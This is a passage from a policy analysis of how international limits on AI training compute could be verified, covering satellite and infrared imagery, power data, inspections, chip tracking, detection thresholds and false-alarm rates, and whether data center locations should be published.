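| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | About 50 to 100 H100s | 4 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | About 500 to 1,000 H100s | 4 years |

Even 1,000 H100e would be enough to violate the strictest limit in about two weeks, and a cluster that size needs only about 1 MW.

Confirming a declared site is fairly easy. Inspectors have its coordinates and stated capacity, which they can check against images, power records and a visit. Showing that no undeclared site exists is much harder, because inspectors would have to rule out every building that could hold one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, warns that AI developers' own reports do not replace outside verification.

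### What images, infrared, energy data and inspections can contribute

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement. Six include satellites, and seven include on-site inspectors.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect that commercial satellites can identify specialized cooling units. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses satellite images to check what governments say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The Federation of American Scientists also cites the IAEA and recommends satellite images as one layer of verification, but it doubts that the images can reveal unknown sites, so it would use them mostly to check declared ones. It adds that images taken during construction may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, which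 is a good reason to start photographing a declared site before the roof is built.

Wasil and colleagues call infrared "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from chips is hard to mask, but the evidence so far only supports using it to show that a known site is running. SatVu and the drone operators discussed earlier knew where to point their cameras, and none of them searched a whole country. Even at Fairwater, one of the two halls gave no strong signal from above.

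Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's electricity use to estimate how many operations it performs, but they expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. The type of chip alone makes the estimate uncertain, since 100 MW could power 82,000 H100 equivalents or 140,000. Small clusters are hard to notice. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a government violating the agreement could refuse to let them.

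Inspections give the most direct evidence. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start right away by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave, whereas chips that securely report their location still need development. Inspections are politically difficult because a government has to let foreigners into sites that may also do military work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media to be most useful when inspectors can visit the suspicious sites. They also propose checking that a facility matches its declared design, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities.

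Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for data centers. A company or government can divide a training run among sites, so 20 clusters of 5,000 chips could do the work of one with 100,000, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders would reliably detect each cluster. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, far fewer than the number of data centers in the world. Most data centers also have no AI chips, so inspecting them all would waste effort and intrude on unrelated work. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring construction, and they think monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic rules, because companies are less able than states to hide their activities.

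### The 10 MW threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, mainly because they can use ordinary cooling equipment. A 0.1 MW site, for example, can use packaged air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

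The only direct test they cite is Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample. It missed four smaller sites, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

This is weak evidence for a precise threshold. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The paper doesn't report how many larger sites there were. If the classifier found 10 out of 10, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 3% if it found 100 out of 100. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

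The amount of computing that each megawatt supports will also rise. By the formula used earlier, 10,000 H100s need about 12 MW of IT power, while B200s with the same total computing capacity need about 8 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. If both trends continued for two years, a new 10 MW site could train a model that would require about 230 MW today. An agreement that relied on satellites would miss more each year unless governments kept lowering its limits and found other ways to detect small sites.

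### A false-alarm example

Even a good test produces many false alarms when it covers thousands of buildings. Suppose a test recognizes 90% of undeclared AI sites but also flags 5% of the other places that resemble them, and that inspectors can visit 200 places a year. These rates are invented. The numbers of comparable places come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took the data center counts from Pilz and Heim:

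| Size of undeclared site | Comparable places | False alarms | Time to inspect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,325 data centers | 66 | 4 months |
| 1 MW | Up to 30,000 data centers | 1,500 | 7.5 years |
| 0.1 MW | At least 1 million US electricity customers | 50,000 | 250 years |

If the world had one undeclared 10 MW site, only about one alarm in 75 would be correct, which is still a manageable workload. For a 1 MW site, about one in 1,700 would be correct.

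The first row uses the top of a range that starts at 335. That figure may still be too low, because the estimate dates from 2023 and probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. It also leaves out crypto mines, factories and hospitals that draw similar amounts of power. The 5% rate is optimistic for small sites, which look more like ordinary buildings.

Adding a second test would remove most of the false alarms. If power records also wrongly flagged 5% of places, independently of errors in the images, the 66 false alarms would fall to about three and the 1,500 to 75. The two tests together would catch 81% of undeclared sites instead of 90%. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, which is probably too optimistic. A refrigerated warehouse has both large cooling units and a steady load, so both tests could easily flag it by mistake.

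### The limit set by chip production

Chip production limits the size of any hidden cluster, which could have no more chips than the total that researchers cannot trace to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million untraced.

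This is a loose limit. A million H100s would need about 1,200 MW of IT power, nearly as much as Colossus 2, the largest known site. But a site that large would be hard to miss in satellite images, so the two methods are more useful together. Spreading the million chips across sites of less than 10 MW would take more than 120 sites, each with employees, suppliers and a power source that might reveal it.

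Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't always reveal where it is. When Epoch AI could trace 78% of chips to an owner, its map of data centers covered only about 15% of chips. Coverage has since risen to an estimated 46% of AI computing, so roughly half is still in places that no public map shows. Under an agreement, governments could require the known owners to declare the rest. The limit is less reliable for chips that a country makes itself, because outsiders have to estimate production as well as sales.

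If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. This is a strong reason to start keeping records early, since every year of untracked sales makes that first search bigger.

### Deliberate concealment

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult. They describe this as one of the most uncertain parts of their analysis.

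Sources that don't depend on a site's appearance can restore some confidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. They cite a US program that pays people who report securities violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for helping to bring about a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch in 2016. A similar program for AI might work well for large projects that employ many people, but an authoritarian government could do a lot to stop its citizens from using it.

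Some doubt will remain, and governments will have to decide how much they can accept. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks compares this with the 1963 negotiations to ban nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections would settle the doubtful cases. They left underground tests out of the treaty. According to the article, monitoring computing resources is the most straightforward way to verify limits on advanced AI, because data centers and their power sources are visible. A compromise similar to the 1963 treaty would be to limit only large sites, which would be easier to verify but would leave small ones free to operate.

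### What no image shows

Satellite images don't show which model a data center is training, or for whom. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal who uses it or how much. This is a serious gap for an agreement that limits training, because a fully declared site could still be used to break the rules.

Scher and Thiergart propose closing this gap by accounting for chip use. A data center would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would verify samples by rerunning some of the work. The operator would then have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. The unverified share would have to be very small. If inspectors verified 95% of the work at a site with 10,000 H100e running at 40% of peak speed, the other 5% could still include about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a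 year, more than the two lower limits in the table above allow.

Another proposal is to restrict the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups could answer users' requests but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the connections from inside the building.

Images would be more useful if an agreement required a site to shut down completely. Koopmanschap and Barten see a shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave too much doubt. Repeated thermal images could help confirm that the cooling equipment stayed cold, and would probably show if a large site restarted.

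### Whether to publish exact locations

The case for publishing is that people should be able to find out what is being built near them and check it against permits. Vindman made this argument for his bill, saying residents deserve to know who is building data centers and whether they will pay some of the cost through their electricity bills. Publication also lets other researchers correct mistakes, as an industry expert did for Epoch AI's entry on Prometheus. Investors and cloud companies can already buy this information from commercial trackers, so keeping it off free maps mostly disadvantages everyone else.

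Opponents of disclosure cite security. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, warned the EU that published figures on energy use and data traffic could show attackers which sites matter most. The American government's list of ENERGY STAR certified data centers gives only the state for each one, "to respect security concerns". However, at least one entry has a street address as its name, which shows how hard it is to withhold a location.

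Foreign governments are unlikely to need a public map, since they can buy satellite images or take their own. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes a 2025 report on weaknesses at American sites, but removing the sites' addresses from a map would do little to fix those weaknesses. A public map is a more serious concern when attackers have few resources and might not otherwise know which of many similar buildings is important. Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 also made physical attacks on data centers a more realistic worry than when most of these maps began.

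It is probably reasonable to publish the locations of large campuses, since anyone nearby can see them and their addresses are often in tax notices and building records. Details that would help someone disable a site, such as which equipment has no backup, are more dangerous to publish and add little to public debate. Deciding whether to publish a location is harder for an AI cluster in a shared building, because a map might reveal its presence to people nearby who don't know about it. For these clusters, it may be enough to publish the city and approximate capacity and give the exact address only to regulators.
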